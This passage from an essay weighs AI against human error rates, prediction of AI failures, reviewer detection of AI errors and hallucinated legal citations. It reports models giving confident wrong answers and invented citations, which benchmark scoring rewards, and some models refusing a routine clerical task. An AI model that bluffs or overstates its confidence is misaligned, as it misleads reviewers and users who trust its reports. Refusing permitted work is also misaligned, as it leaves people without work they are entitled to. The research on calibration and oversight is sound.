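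A fixed test is better for tracking change. On SimpleBench, o1-preview got 58% of questions wrong and Claude Fable 5.1 got 13% wrong, so failures on that sort of question have become rarer. But developers may have trained newer models on similar puzzles, and progress on puzzles might not carry over to insurance claims.

Some evidence also suggests that reasoning makes models' errors more like people's. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested people and small language models on code deliberately made hard to read. Tasks that people found hard also tended to be hard for models trained to reason, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.47, but the correlation was close to zero for models without that training. Even with a correlation of 0.47, a model could still find many tasks unexpectedly easy or hard. The models tested were also far smaller than those that companies now sell.

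After early use of one of the strongest current models, Ethan Mollick's impression is that the unevenness of AI's abilities "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which makes it harder to describe (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026). If he is right, users will meet fewer absurd answers but may also be less sure what to watch for. On present evidence, failures on easy cases have become much rarer in text but remain common in demanding visual work. Nobody has shown how common they are in ordinary professional casework.

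### Slips by trained people

People also fail at things they know how to do. The psychologist James Reason distinguished slips, in which someone has the right plan but carries it out wrongly, from mistakes, in which the plan itself is wrong. Slips are most common in familiar work that people do without much thought, so expertise doesn't prevent them. Hospitals mark the limb before surgery, for example, because a surgeon who knows left from right can still operate on the wrong side.

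Experts can also miss something obvious because they are looking for something else. In a 2013 experiment by Drew, Võ and Wolfe, 24 radiologists searched chest scans for small lumps called nodules. The last scan included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists didn't notice it, though eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it. The gorilla was unexpected and missing it had no medical consequence, but radiologists also miss real nodules. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists never looked directly at about 30% of the nodules they missed.

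HEART, a safety engineering method that J. C. Williams introduced in the 1980s, assigns a typical human error rate to each kind of task. The rate is 55% for a wholly unfamiliar task done at speed, 16% for a complex task that needs skill, and 2% for a routine task done quickly. It falls to 0.04% for a routine task done with great care by an experienced person who has time to correct errors. These are rough estimates, but they imply that people very rarely make errors on routine tasks under good conditions, and that haste can raise the error rate on such tasks about fiftyfold.

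People also fail on easy cases, so a single absurd AI error proves little. But human and AI errors seem to arise under different circumstances. Human slips depend heavily on working conditions, such as haste and interruption, which a manager can see and partly control. The AI failures above depend more on details of the case, such as a stated distance or a crossing in a rope.

### A test that would settle the point

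Existing comparisons use puzzles, and the people in them are often few or untrained. A decisive test would use a large random sample of real cases from one job, with none chosen to fool either side. The staff who normally assign the work would label each case easy or hard before anyone worked on it. Trained professionals and a current AI system would do the same cases under normal working conditions, including time pressure for the people and the usual tools for the AI. Specialists would decide which answers were correct without knowing whether a person or the AI gave them.

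The table shows three possible results for 10,000 cases, of which staff expect 9,000 to be easy. The numbers are invented.

| | Errors on easy cases | Errors on hard cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 18 | 82 | 100 |
| AI with the same error rate | 54 | 46 | 100 |
| More accurate AI | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The second row would confirm that AI has more difficulty discordance than people with the same error rate. If reviewers check only the hard cases and catch every error there, they would miss 54 of the AI's errors and 18 of the professionals'. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. With a tenth as many cases, they would miss about five and two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

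The more accurate AI in the third row also has a strange error pattern, since half its errors are on easy cases, compared with 18% of the professionals'. But only ten of its errors get past the same reviewers. An employer should therefore count the errors a system makes on cases nobody checks, because the share of its errors that look absurd can rise even as the work gets safer.

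## Whether a failure can be predicted before it happens

If staff can't tell which cases an AI system will get wrong, a tool might be able to. The most useful warning comes before the work starts, because a manager can then give the case to a person. A warning that comes with the finished answer still lets a reviewer check the answer, unless the system has already acted on it.

### The system's own confidence

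The easiest method is to ask the system how sure it is. Rabanser and colleagues did this with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and spring 2026. The most recent were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models worked as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent serves a simulated airline customer and can issue refunds or change bookings. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

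The researchers ran each task five times. They also reworded each task in five ways, using typos and abbreviations like those of real users. In other runs, they made tools fail at random or changed the format of dates and field names. Most models handled broken tools and new formats well. But rewording made several models much less accurate on GAIA, so a model that succeeds on one wording of a request may fail on another.

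When an agent finished a task, Rabanser and colleagues asked it to rate its confidence in the result from 0 to 100. The agent could review everything it had done, and the prompt told it to consider any errors along the way. They chose this method because ordinary customers can use it, whereas most other methods require access to a model's internal workings, a separate predictor or a second model as judge.

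Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. On GAIA, the stated confidence of the newer Claude models came close to their actual success rates, and Opus 4.7 was slightly underconfident. On τ-bench, every agent was still severely overconfident, though the newest Claude models were somewhat less so.

Discrimination, which matters more for finding errors, has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. Even on τ-bench it remains poor. For most models, accepting only the most confident answers would have been no better than picking answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gave a modest advantage on τ-bench, while most models gave one on GAIA. The τ-bench results also come from only 26 tasks, so a model that fails five of them provides only five failures with which to measure discrimination.

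Some of the apparent overconfidence comes from faulty grading. An agent that solves a task and reports high confidence will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Calibration scores were better on the 26 sound tasks than on all 50. An insurer that tests a system against the insurer's past decisions could have the same problem, because some of those decisions may have been wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues think such tests would give early warning of failures like one at Air Canada. Its chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which was against the airline's policy, and a tribunal ordered the airline to pay. A calibration test could have shown that the chatbot was overconfident in general, but the airline would have needed good discrimination to pick out that particular answer.

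The agents rated their confidence after the task, so these results apply to completed answers, not incoming cases. By then, a τ-bench agent that doubts its decision may already have issued the refund. A company could hold every refund until the agent has rated its confidence, but it couldn't use that rating to decide beforehand who should handle the customer's case.

### Warnings before the work starts

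*LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (2026) measures a model's confidence before it attempts a problem. For mathematical problems, the prompt tells the model not to solve the problem or work out any steps, but only to state how likely it would be to answer correctly in one attempt. As the title indicates, models had some success at predicting failure this way, but were poor at predicting which form of teamwork between models would be worth its cost.

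A model's confidence may not be the best self-rating for predicting its failures. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), models rated themselves on several qualities, and for most models another rating separated failures from successes better than confidence did. Ratings of effort added the most information beyond confidence. Simply combining all the ratings made the predictions worse, so someone has to use past results to work out how much weight to give each one.

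A developer can also look inside the model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) predicts success from a model's internal activity before the model writes anything. The signal reflects what is difficult for that model, which differs systematically from what people find difficult, so it may catch failures on cases that look easy to people. The researchers used the signal to choose a model for each problem and matched the accuracy of a more expensive approach at 70% lower cost. But the signal wasn't always reliable, and most companies that pay to use a leading model can't see its internal activity.

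### Predictions from outside the system

An assessor is a separate program that predicts whether an AI system will succeed on a particular case, without running the system. It learns from the system's past attempts, which someone has marked. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) says that earlier assessors relied on features of the text that people found hard to interpret, and that they usually did badly on unfamiliar kinds of question. Even so, one assessor the paper mentions, a small language model trained to predict a larger one's results, rejected nearly half of the cases the larger one would have failed. In another study the paper cites, people were only slightly better than chance at predicting GPT-4's performance.

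ADeLe describes each question by what it demands. GPT-4o follows written instructions to score the question from 0 to 5 on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning or working out what someone else believes. Five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how much material it includes. A separate number records how hard the answer is to guess. As a rule of thumb, each step up a scale means that about a tenth as many people could meet the demand. GPT-4o's scores agreed well with those of five of the researchers who developed ADeLe, who scored samples by hand and then settled their differences.

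The researchers ran 15 language models on 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and recorded how each model's success fell as each demand rose. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets about half the questions right when no other demand is higher. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail despite its strength on the third scale, because the demand on the second scale is 4 and the model's ability there is only 2.

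This comparison explains failures well, but the researchers predict them better with a random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees. It learns from a model's past results which combinations of demands tend to end in failure. The table gives its average performance across the 15 models.

| Questions to predict | Discrimination (AUROC) | Average gap between forecast and actual success rates |
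|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| Tasks it had not learned from | 0.81 | 2 percentage points |
| Benchmarks it had not learned from | 0.75 | 4 percentage points |

The researchers trained a language model to make the same forecasts directly from the text. It did as well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new ones. Someone who knew only a model's average accuracy would score 0.5.

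*ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft, whose researchers helped develop the method, reports an accuracy of about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. That figure probably comes from the Nature paper, which reports an AUROC of 0.882 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, but an AUROC isn't the share of forecasts that come true. That share would also be a poor guide. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been right 71% of the time without identifying any failures.

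The results may not carry over to current systems. The newest models in the study, such as OpenAI's o1, came out around the end of 2024, and the benchmarks had few questions hard enough to challenge the best of them. The study covers only text questions with objective answers, and the researchers removed questions when their two automatic graders didn't clearly agree, whereas ordinary casework includes many disputable cases. But the weaker result on new benchmarks need not be a problem for an organisation that can train an assessor on its own past cases. Zhou and colleagues think that wider coverage of the possible demands could make forecasts for new tasks as good as those for familiar ones.

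A more basic limit is that ADeLe must make the same forecast for any two questions with the same scores. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that two wordings of one question would usually get the same scores even if a model answered only one of them correctly. GPT-5.2's failure to tell whether 11000 has an odd or even number of 1s would also be hard to foresee, because the four-digit strings it handled correctly make almost identical demands. ADeLe is therefore best at predicting failures that come from difficulty, and is much less likely to catch the failures on easy-looking cases that supporters of a stricter standard worry about most.

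An assessor can also score well just by learning which cases are hard and which models are weak. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) checks for this in agents that write software, using pairs of runs in which two models attempted the same problem and only one succeeded. An assessor that relies only on which model is generally better will be right when the weaker model fails and wrong when the stronger one does. It can beat chance on both kinds of pair only by using information about the run itself.

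### Running the same case more than once

If a system succeeds on a case in half its runs, nobody can tell from the case alone which runs will fail. Running the system on the same case again can reveal this sort of failure, because the answers will often differ.

Rabanser and colleagues measure how much an agent's results vary between runs of the same task. If the agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs, the task's consistency score is (2*p* − 1)². Over five runs, five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Scores were modest for all 15 models, and the latest ones weren't reliably better on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of attempting a task.

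In *Beyond accuracy: evaluating the reliability of large language models for medical assessment*, Hui Zhang, Lihui Qu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on repeated runs of a clerical task. They gave each model a 60-question endocrinology exam and asked it to fill in a table with eight details of each question, such as its chapter, difficulty and score. The models didn't have to answer the questions. Each model did the task three times through its ordinary website, in May and June 2026.

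Five models got at least 90% of the questions entirely right across the three runs, and the other seven got less than 70%. Three of those seven, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, made no mistakes in the runs they finished, but produced nothing usable in one or two of their three runs. Some refused the task or the file, and the website cut Kimi off partway through. Someone who tried GLM-5.1 once would have had a two-in-three chance of seeing a perfect table. These failures are a nuisance but not very dangerous, because a missing table is obvious.

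Other faults recurred. On every run, Qwen 3.7 filled in only five of the 60 questions. GPT-5.5 finished all three runs but got every detail right for only about a quarter of the questions, mostly because it shortened or rewrote the descriptions of what each question tested. The researchers class its performance as stable but low quality.

The most worrying error was subtle. The examiner had marked an introductory question as needing only awareness of the topic, and four models changed this to mastery, the highest level. DeepSeek made the change in only one of three runs, so comparing its runs would have exposed the error. That check would not work on a model that made the same change every time.

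The researchers acknowledge that three runs can show that a model sometimes fails but are too few to measure how often. A model that fails one run in five has a 51% chance of passing all three. If a model fails one of three runs, its true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1% to about 90%.

Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases. It gives the same wrong answer every time on 60 of them and is right half the time on another 80, so it makes about 100 errors per run. If the insurer runs every case five times and flags any case on which the answers differ, it will flag about 75 of the 80 uncertain cases. Of the five or so it doesn't flag, two or three will have been wrong on all five runs. It won't flag any of the 60 cases that always go wrong, even with a hundred runs. An assessor, by contrast, can learn to recognise a type of case that always goes wrong but can't foresee a chance failure.

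Combining methods therefore makes sense. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) finds that adding the rate of agreement between repeated runs to measures of a model's uncertainty consistently improves the detection of reasoning failures. For some models and tasks, skipping the repeated runs on the 30% of questions with the highest confidence reduced the computation needed without missing more failures.

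### What a flag is worth when errors are rare

Suppose a system gets 100 of 10,000 cases wrong, and a predictor flags 80% of the errors and 5% of the correct answers. It will flag 80 errors and miss 20. It will also flag 495 of the 9,900 correct answers, so only about one flag in seven will mark an error.

This predictor would still be very useful. The 575 cases it flags include 80 errors, compared with about six in 575 cases chosen at random. If reviewers correct every flagged error, 0.2% of cases go out wrong, the same rate as in the earlier example, where a person errs on 2% of cases and reviewers catch 90% of the errors. But reviewers still have to recognise the error in a flagged case. If they recognise only half of the flagged errors, 60 of the 100 errors will get through.

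Flags also become less informative as the system improves. If the system made ten errors in 10,000 cases, the same predictor would flag eight of them along with about 500 correct answers. About one flag in 63 would mark a real error, and reviewers might well stop taking the flags seriously.

The predictor in this example is much better than ADeLe. If its scores for good and bad answers follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.96. The table shows how predictors with lower AUROCs would perform on the same 10,000 cases, under the same assumption.

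| AUROC | Errors flagged, out of 100, if it flags 5% of good answers | Good answers it must flag to catch 80 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 (the example) | 80 | 495 |
| 0.84 (ADeLe, familiar tasks) | 41 | about 2,800 |
| 0.81 (ADeLe, new tasks) | 34 | about 3,400 |
| 0.75 (ADeLe, new benchmarks) | 24 | about 4,500 |

The comparison is rough because most of the models in ADeLe's tests had error rates far above 1%, but it suggests that an assessor of that quality would have to send more than a quarter of the good answers to reviewers to catch 80% of the errors. An insurer might accept that, since checking 2,900 claims is less work than checking 10,000, but an emergency department might not if each false flag delays a patient's treatment.

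How good a predictor needs to be depends on how many errors are acceptable. To match the person who lets through errors in 0.2% of cases, a system with a 1% error rate needs a predictor that flags 80% of its errors, or 89% if reviewers miss a tenth of the errors they check. If only one error in 10,000 cases is acceptable, which is about the limit at the strictest level of IEC 61508, the predictor has to flag 99% of the errors and reviewers have to correct them all. The predictor in the example could flag that many only by also flagging about 44% of the good answers. To do so while flagging only 5% of the good answers, it would need an AUROC of nearly 0.998, and ADeLe's best result for any model was 0.88. For work with such strict limits, making the system more accurate is more realistic than predicting its errors.

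Showing that a predictor works also requires many known errors. If it flags 80 out of 100, the true share of errors it catches could be from about 71% to 87%. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of errors, a tester would need about 300 errors, and the predictor would have to flag every one. At an error rate of 1%, finding 300 errors takes about 30,000 cases with carefully checked answers.

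## Whether reviewers notice a wrong answer from an AI

When no tool has flagged an error, a reviewer has to notice it in the finished work. People who make mistakes often leave signs of them. An assessor who is unsure about a foreign hospital bill may write that the treatment "seems to be covered", forget to cite the policy, or leave the sums half finished. Reviewers also read a colleague's files more closely if they know that colleague is careless. Much of ordinary review depends on these cues.

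A language model's wrong answers are often grammatical and neatly laid out, with an exact date or sum. This can mislead a reviewer, because good form is some evidence of care in a person's work. A person who cites a document in full and in the right format has probably had it in front of them, but a model can produce the same citation whether or not the document exists.

Readers may not know that a model wrote the text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments, with 4,600 participants, in which people judged whether a person or an AI had written a short self-description. They were right 50% to 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. In another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55%, though people who use language models for writing every day do much better. An office can solve this by labelling AI work, but a label on every AI answer won't show which ones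 are wrong.

Readers rely less on a model's answer when it expresses uncertainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". Expressions of uncertainty would therefore be a useful cue if models used them mainly when they were wrong.

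### Why models guess instead of admitting doubt

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident wrong answers to two stages of training. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. It learns spelling and grammar well because their patterns recur constantly. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can learn one only if it appears often enough in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear just once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if the text contains no errors. The wrong answers will still look like birthdays. Kalai and colleagues asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

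Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the tests developers compete on discourage this. Suppose a model can answer 70 of a test's 100 questions correctly and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others right. If it answers "I don't know" to the other 30, it scores 70 and makes no errors. If it guesses, it scores about 76 and makes about 24 errors. A developer who chooses the version with the higher score will get the one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know".

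One proposal is to deduct points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. To make guessing worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, the penalty should be *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For a threshold of 75%, that is three points. The model that guesses would then score 76 − 72 = 4, while the one that doesn't answer when unsure would still score 70.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) have since tested this on four models from late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, they report that the models declined more of the 4,326 factual questions as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. But with a penalty of three or nine points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score with a three-point penalty means that fewer than 75% of the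 answers a model gave were right.

Some newer models decline to answer more often. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors than the older o4-mini on the same questions because it often declines, but o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy even though it gets more than three-quarters of them wrong. The researchers also tested a simple safeguard in which a model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. This reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out, but it improved every model's score under the stated penalties.

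Confident guessing therefore seems to result partly from how developers choose models, and they could change that. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* likewise says that such errors are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer.

### What readers can tell from an answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities that the models assigned to their answers internally, which users don't normally see.

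The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers scored only 0.59 to 0.60, little better than chance. The models' explanations therefore conveyed little of the information in those probabilities about which answers were doubtful.

Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words, while the shortest responses had about nine words and gave no reasons. Across the models, readers had an AUROC of 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest responses, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A reviewer who finds a detailed report reassuring may be relying on its length.

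Steyvers and colleagues also had the models express low, medium or high confidence in words. In cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The readers' own answers to the questions didn't improve, probably because they didn't know enough to find better ones. That matters less in an office where the reviewer can pass a doubtful case to a specialist.

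The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The participants were not experts, so the results, like those of Zhou and colleagues' study of people marking model answers, apply more to the public than to professional reviewers.

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could consult any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a supposed AI search engine, which was wrong on half the questions.

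When the AI was wrong, people who saw its answers without any expression of doubt got 33.0% of questions right, compared with 64.7% for people without the AI. When it was right, they got 88.5% right, compared with 77.9% without it. A wrong answer lowered accuracy about three times as much as a right one raised it. If those effects stayed the same at other error rates, the AI would have to be right about 75% of the time to help these participants overall.

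Using the AI made people less accurate, but much less so when it expressed doubt. In one group, half the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". That group got 72.8% of all questions right, compared with 63.9% for the group that saw no doubt and 74.2% for people without the AI. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. The AI expressed doubt as often about its right answers as about its wrong ones, so a system that expressed doubt mainly when it was wrong should help more. But first-person doubt made people less willing to use the system, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid it.

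Participants opened the source links in the AI's answers for only about a third of the questions, but they reported relying on their own reading of the links about twice as often as they opened them. One participant said they assumed an answer was right if a link's title agreed with it. Although links make an answer easier to check, they can also give the impression that someone already has.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

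Experts also follow bad advice. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
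|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The first column shows how the reviewers did with correct advice. Without any AI, they might have been right less than 80% of the time, so the table may overstate the harm from the wrong suggestions. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than a hospital would probably tolerate.

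Very experienced readers did better in a 2025 study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers assessed 20 scans with and without AI, which marked harmless features on some of the scans as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers called 63.3% of those scans unremarkable without the AI, but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable both times. With so few readers, this is weak evidence that experience protects people completely, but both studies suggest that it helps.

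An AI's agreement can also reassure a reader for no good reason. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, radiology residents explained why they had changed their assessments after seeing an AI's output. Some changed a rating because the AI pointed out something they had missed. When they changed only their confidence, it was usually because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment.

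Warnings may not stop reviewers from accepting an AI's wrong answers. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, cites evidence that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

Studies of this kind need a comparison group that works without AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, another 2026 study of radiology residents, counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. But some residents might have given the same wrong answer without the AI, and counting matches can't distinguish them from residents the AI misled.

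### Why people miss rare errors

People are more likely to miss something when it seldom appears, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that participants in a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner missed 7% of the targets they searched for when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have since found the effect in radiologists and airport security staff, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. One reason is that people's minds wander, according to *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people searching for rare or common targets.

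If reviewing AI output is similar, reviewers will catch a smaller share of a system's errors as it becomes more accurate, but the system can still be safer. In Wolfe's experiment, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The share of images with a missed target therefore fell from 3.5% to 0.3%. It would have fallen to 0.07% if people had still missed only 7% of targets, so most of the benefit of having fewer targets remained despite the low-prevalence effect. The same effect would apply to reviewing a very accurate colleague's work, since reviewers would also find few errors there.

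The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but it also caused more false alarms. An insurer could similarly plant known errors among its AI's decisions, which would also let it measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

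Reviewers may also choose to check less as a system improves, and that can be sensible. Lijo (2026) works this out in *Counting the Bandages* for a reviewer who takes an average of five minutes to find an error. An error takes ten minutes to fix if the reviewer finds it and 600 if it gets through, so catching one saves 590 minutes. An extra minute of checking has about a one in five chance of finding an error that is still there. The extra minute is therefore worthwhile as long as the chance that an error remains is above 5/590, or 0.85%.

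The reviewer stops at that point whatever the system's error rate. If 20% of drafts contain an error, the reviewer should spend about 16 minutes on each and will catch 96% of the errors. If only 2% do, about four minutes is enough, and the reviewer will catch 58%. Either way, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. Better accuracy saves time but doesn't make the work safer until the system's own error rate falls below 0.85%, when checking is no longer worthwhile. The exact result depends on simple assumptions about how people find errors. It also depends on costs, so reviewers should check for longer when an error would do more damage.

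A reviewer who overestimates the system will check too little. Lijo tested this with an AI model as the reviewer, checking briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. When the model was told the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When it was told a tenth of that rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. People may not respond as strongly, but they seldom know a system's true error rate on their own cases.

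### Invented court cases

In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of legal decisions about material that AI invented or misrepresented. It lists ten invented cases for *Mata*. The database held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

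A court case invented by an AI can have a plausible name, court and date in the correct format, so a reader can't tell from the text alone that it is fake. But it is one of the easiest AI errors to catch, because anyone who looks up the case will find that it doesn't exist. Court filings that cite invented cases show that people failed to do this easy check.

Sometimes the courts don't check either. In May 2026, Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order and barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. Charlotin records two invented citations and two misrepresented ones in the case. In Québec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on nonexistent legal authorities.

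The database can't show how often reviewers catch such errors, because it leaves out those that nobody noticed. Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions also involve people representing themselves. These people probably had no professional to review their work. Charlotin told the ABA Journal that there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

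The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better models and tools. Lawyers' use of AI seems to have grown over the same period. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The rate of invented cases per AI-assisted filing has therefore probably fallen faster than the number of new cases.

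A false account of a real case is harder to catch than an invented case, because checking that the case exists won't reveal the error. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in a filing didn't exist. He removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees to use AI. Even specialist legal research tools that retrieve real documents made things up 17% to 33% of the time, according to a 2025 article that UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites.

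Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and estimated that at least 146,932 references from 2025 were invented. This count doesn't depend on anyone having complained. Preprint moderators and journal reviewers had caught only a fraction of such errors. Software can check references, so publishers and courts could catch most invented ones without waiting for someone to become suspicious.

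### What people miss in each other's work

Human experts can also sound surer than they should. In a 2013 study by Meyer and colleagues, 118 doctors diagnosed written cases. They got about 55% of the easier cases and 6% of the harder ones right, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10, so a colleague reading their conclusions would have had little warning of the errors. Kalai and colleagues note that students also bluff in written exams, for the same reason that models do, though the researchers think people learn the value of admitting doubt outside school.

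Reviewers miss many errors in work by people. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI tool to look for mistakes in 60 published papers about AI, and the researchers then checked the tool's findings by hand. They confirmed 263 mistakes, more than four per paper, and considered 86 of them substantive. Reviewers and editors had let all 263 through, although some of the authors may have used AI. The tool caught only 60% of the mistakes the researchers planted in a separate test, so the papers probably contained more.

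Doctors may also follow a colleague's bad advice as readily as a machine's. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube and colleagues showed 265 doctors chest X-rays with written advice, some of it wrong. They told some doctors that the advice came from AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice made both groups less accurate. This is the fairest comparison of the two sources here, but only the label differed, so the experiment can't show whether the errors AI really makes are harder to notice than the errors people make.

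Some AI errors are easier to notice than human experts' mistakes, which are likely to be at least plausible. A reviewer will immediately reject a claim that cabbages eat goats, so absurd errors like this get through mainly when nobody reads the work. The errors most likely to get past a careful reader are specific, plausible and hard to check, such as a false summary of a real case.

### Comparing the two detection rates

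The experiments show that people often accept wrong answers from AI, but not that they catch a smaller share of AI errors than of human errors, which the stricter standard depends on. To test this, researchers would need finished work of one kind, some by trained professionals and some by a current AI system, containing the errors that each really makes. Specialists would first establish which answers were wrong, and then the same professional reviewers would check all the work at their normal speed. An employer could use the detection rate for each source to calculate the error rate to require of the AI.

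If people get 2% of cases wrong and the AI gets 0.5% wrong, reviewers may miss a larger share of the AI's errors because they come up less often. Researchers could test whether AI errors are harder to recognise by presenting both kinds at the same rate. Employers also need to know what to expect in practice, which would require presenting each kind at its natural rate. The researchers should also tell only some reviewers which work came from the AI, to find out whether a label helps.

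Such a study would have to be large, because reliably distinguishing a 90% detection rate from an 80% one takes about 200 errors from each source. At these error rates, that means about 10,000 cases done by people and 40,000 done by the AI. Planting extra errors would shorten the study, but reviewers would probably catch more errors than they normally do, because errors would be more common than in practice.

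## How often AI systems fail on the same cases

Reviewers miss many wrong answers from AI, so an organisation may want a second opinion on each case. A second AI opinion is cheap, because the organisation can run the same system again or pay another company for a different one. But a second answer exposes an error only if it differs from the first, so its value depends on how often the two systems fail on the same cases and how often they give the same wrong answer.

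### Copies of one model

Statisticians divide error into bias, which recurs on every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. A bathroom scale has bias if it always reads two kilograms too high, and variance if its reading changes each time the same person steps on it.

If a model gets a case wrong in a share *q* of its runs, its error rate on that case is the sum of *q*² from bias (strictly, bias squared) and *q*(1 − *q*) from variance. If it gets the case wrong every time, all the error comes from bias. If it gets the case wrong in one run out of ten, bias contributes 0.01 to the error rate and variance contributes 0.09. The bias part is also the chance that two separate runs both fail, so it measures how much error two copies of the model share.

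The system described earlier makes about 100 errors in 10,000 cases: 60 on cases it always gets wrong, and 40 among 80 cases it gets wrong half the time. A second copy will repeat the 60 and about 20 of the 40, so it will expose only about 20 of the first copy's 100 errors. Bias therefore accounts for 80% of the error, and the copies have an error correlation of about 0.8.

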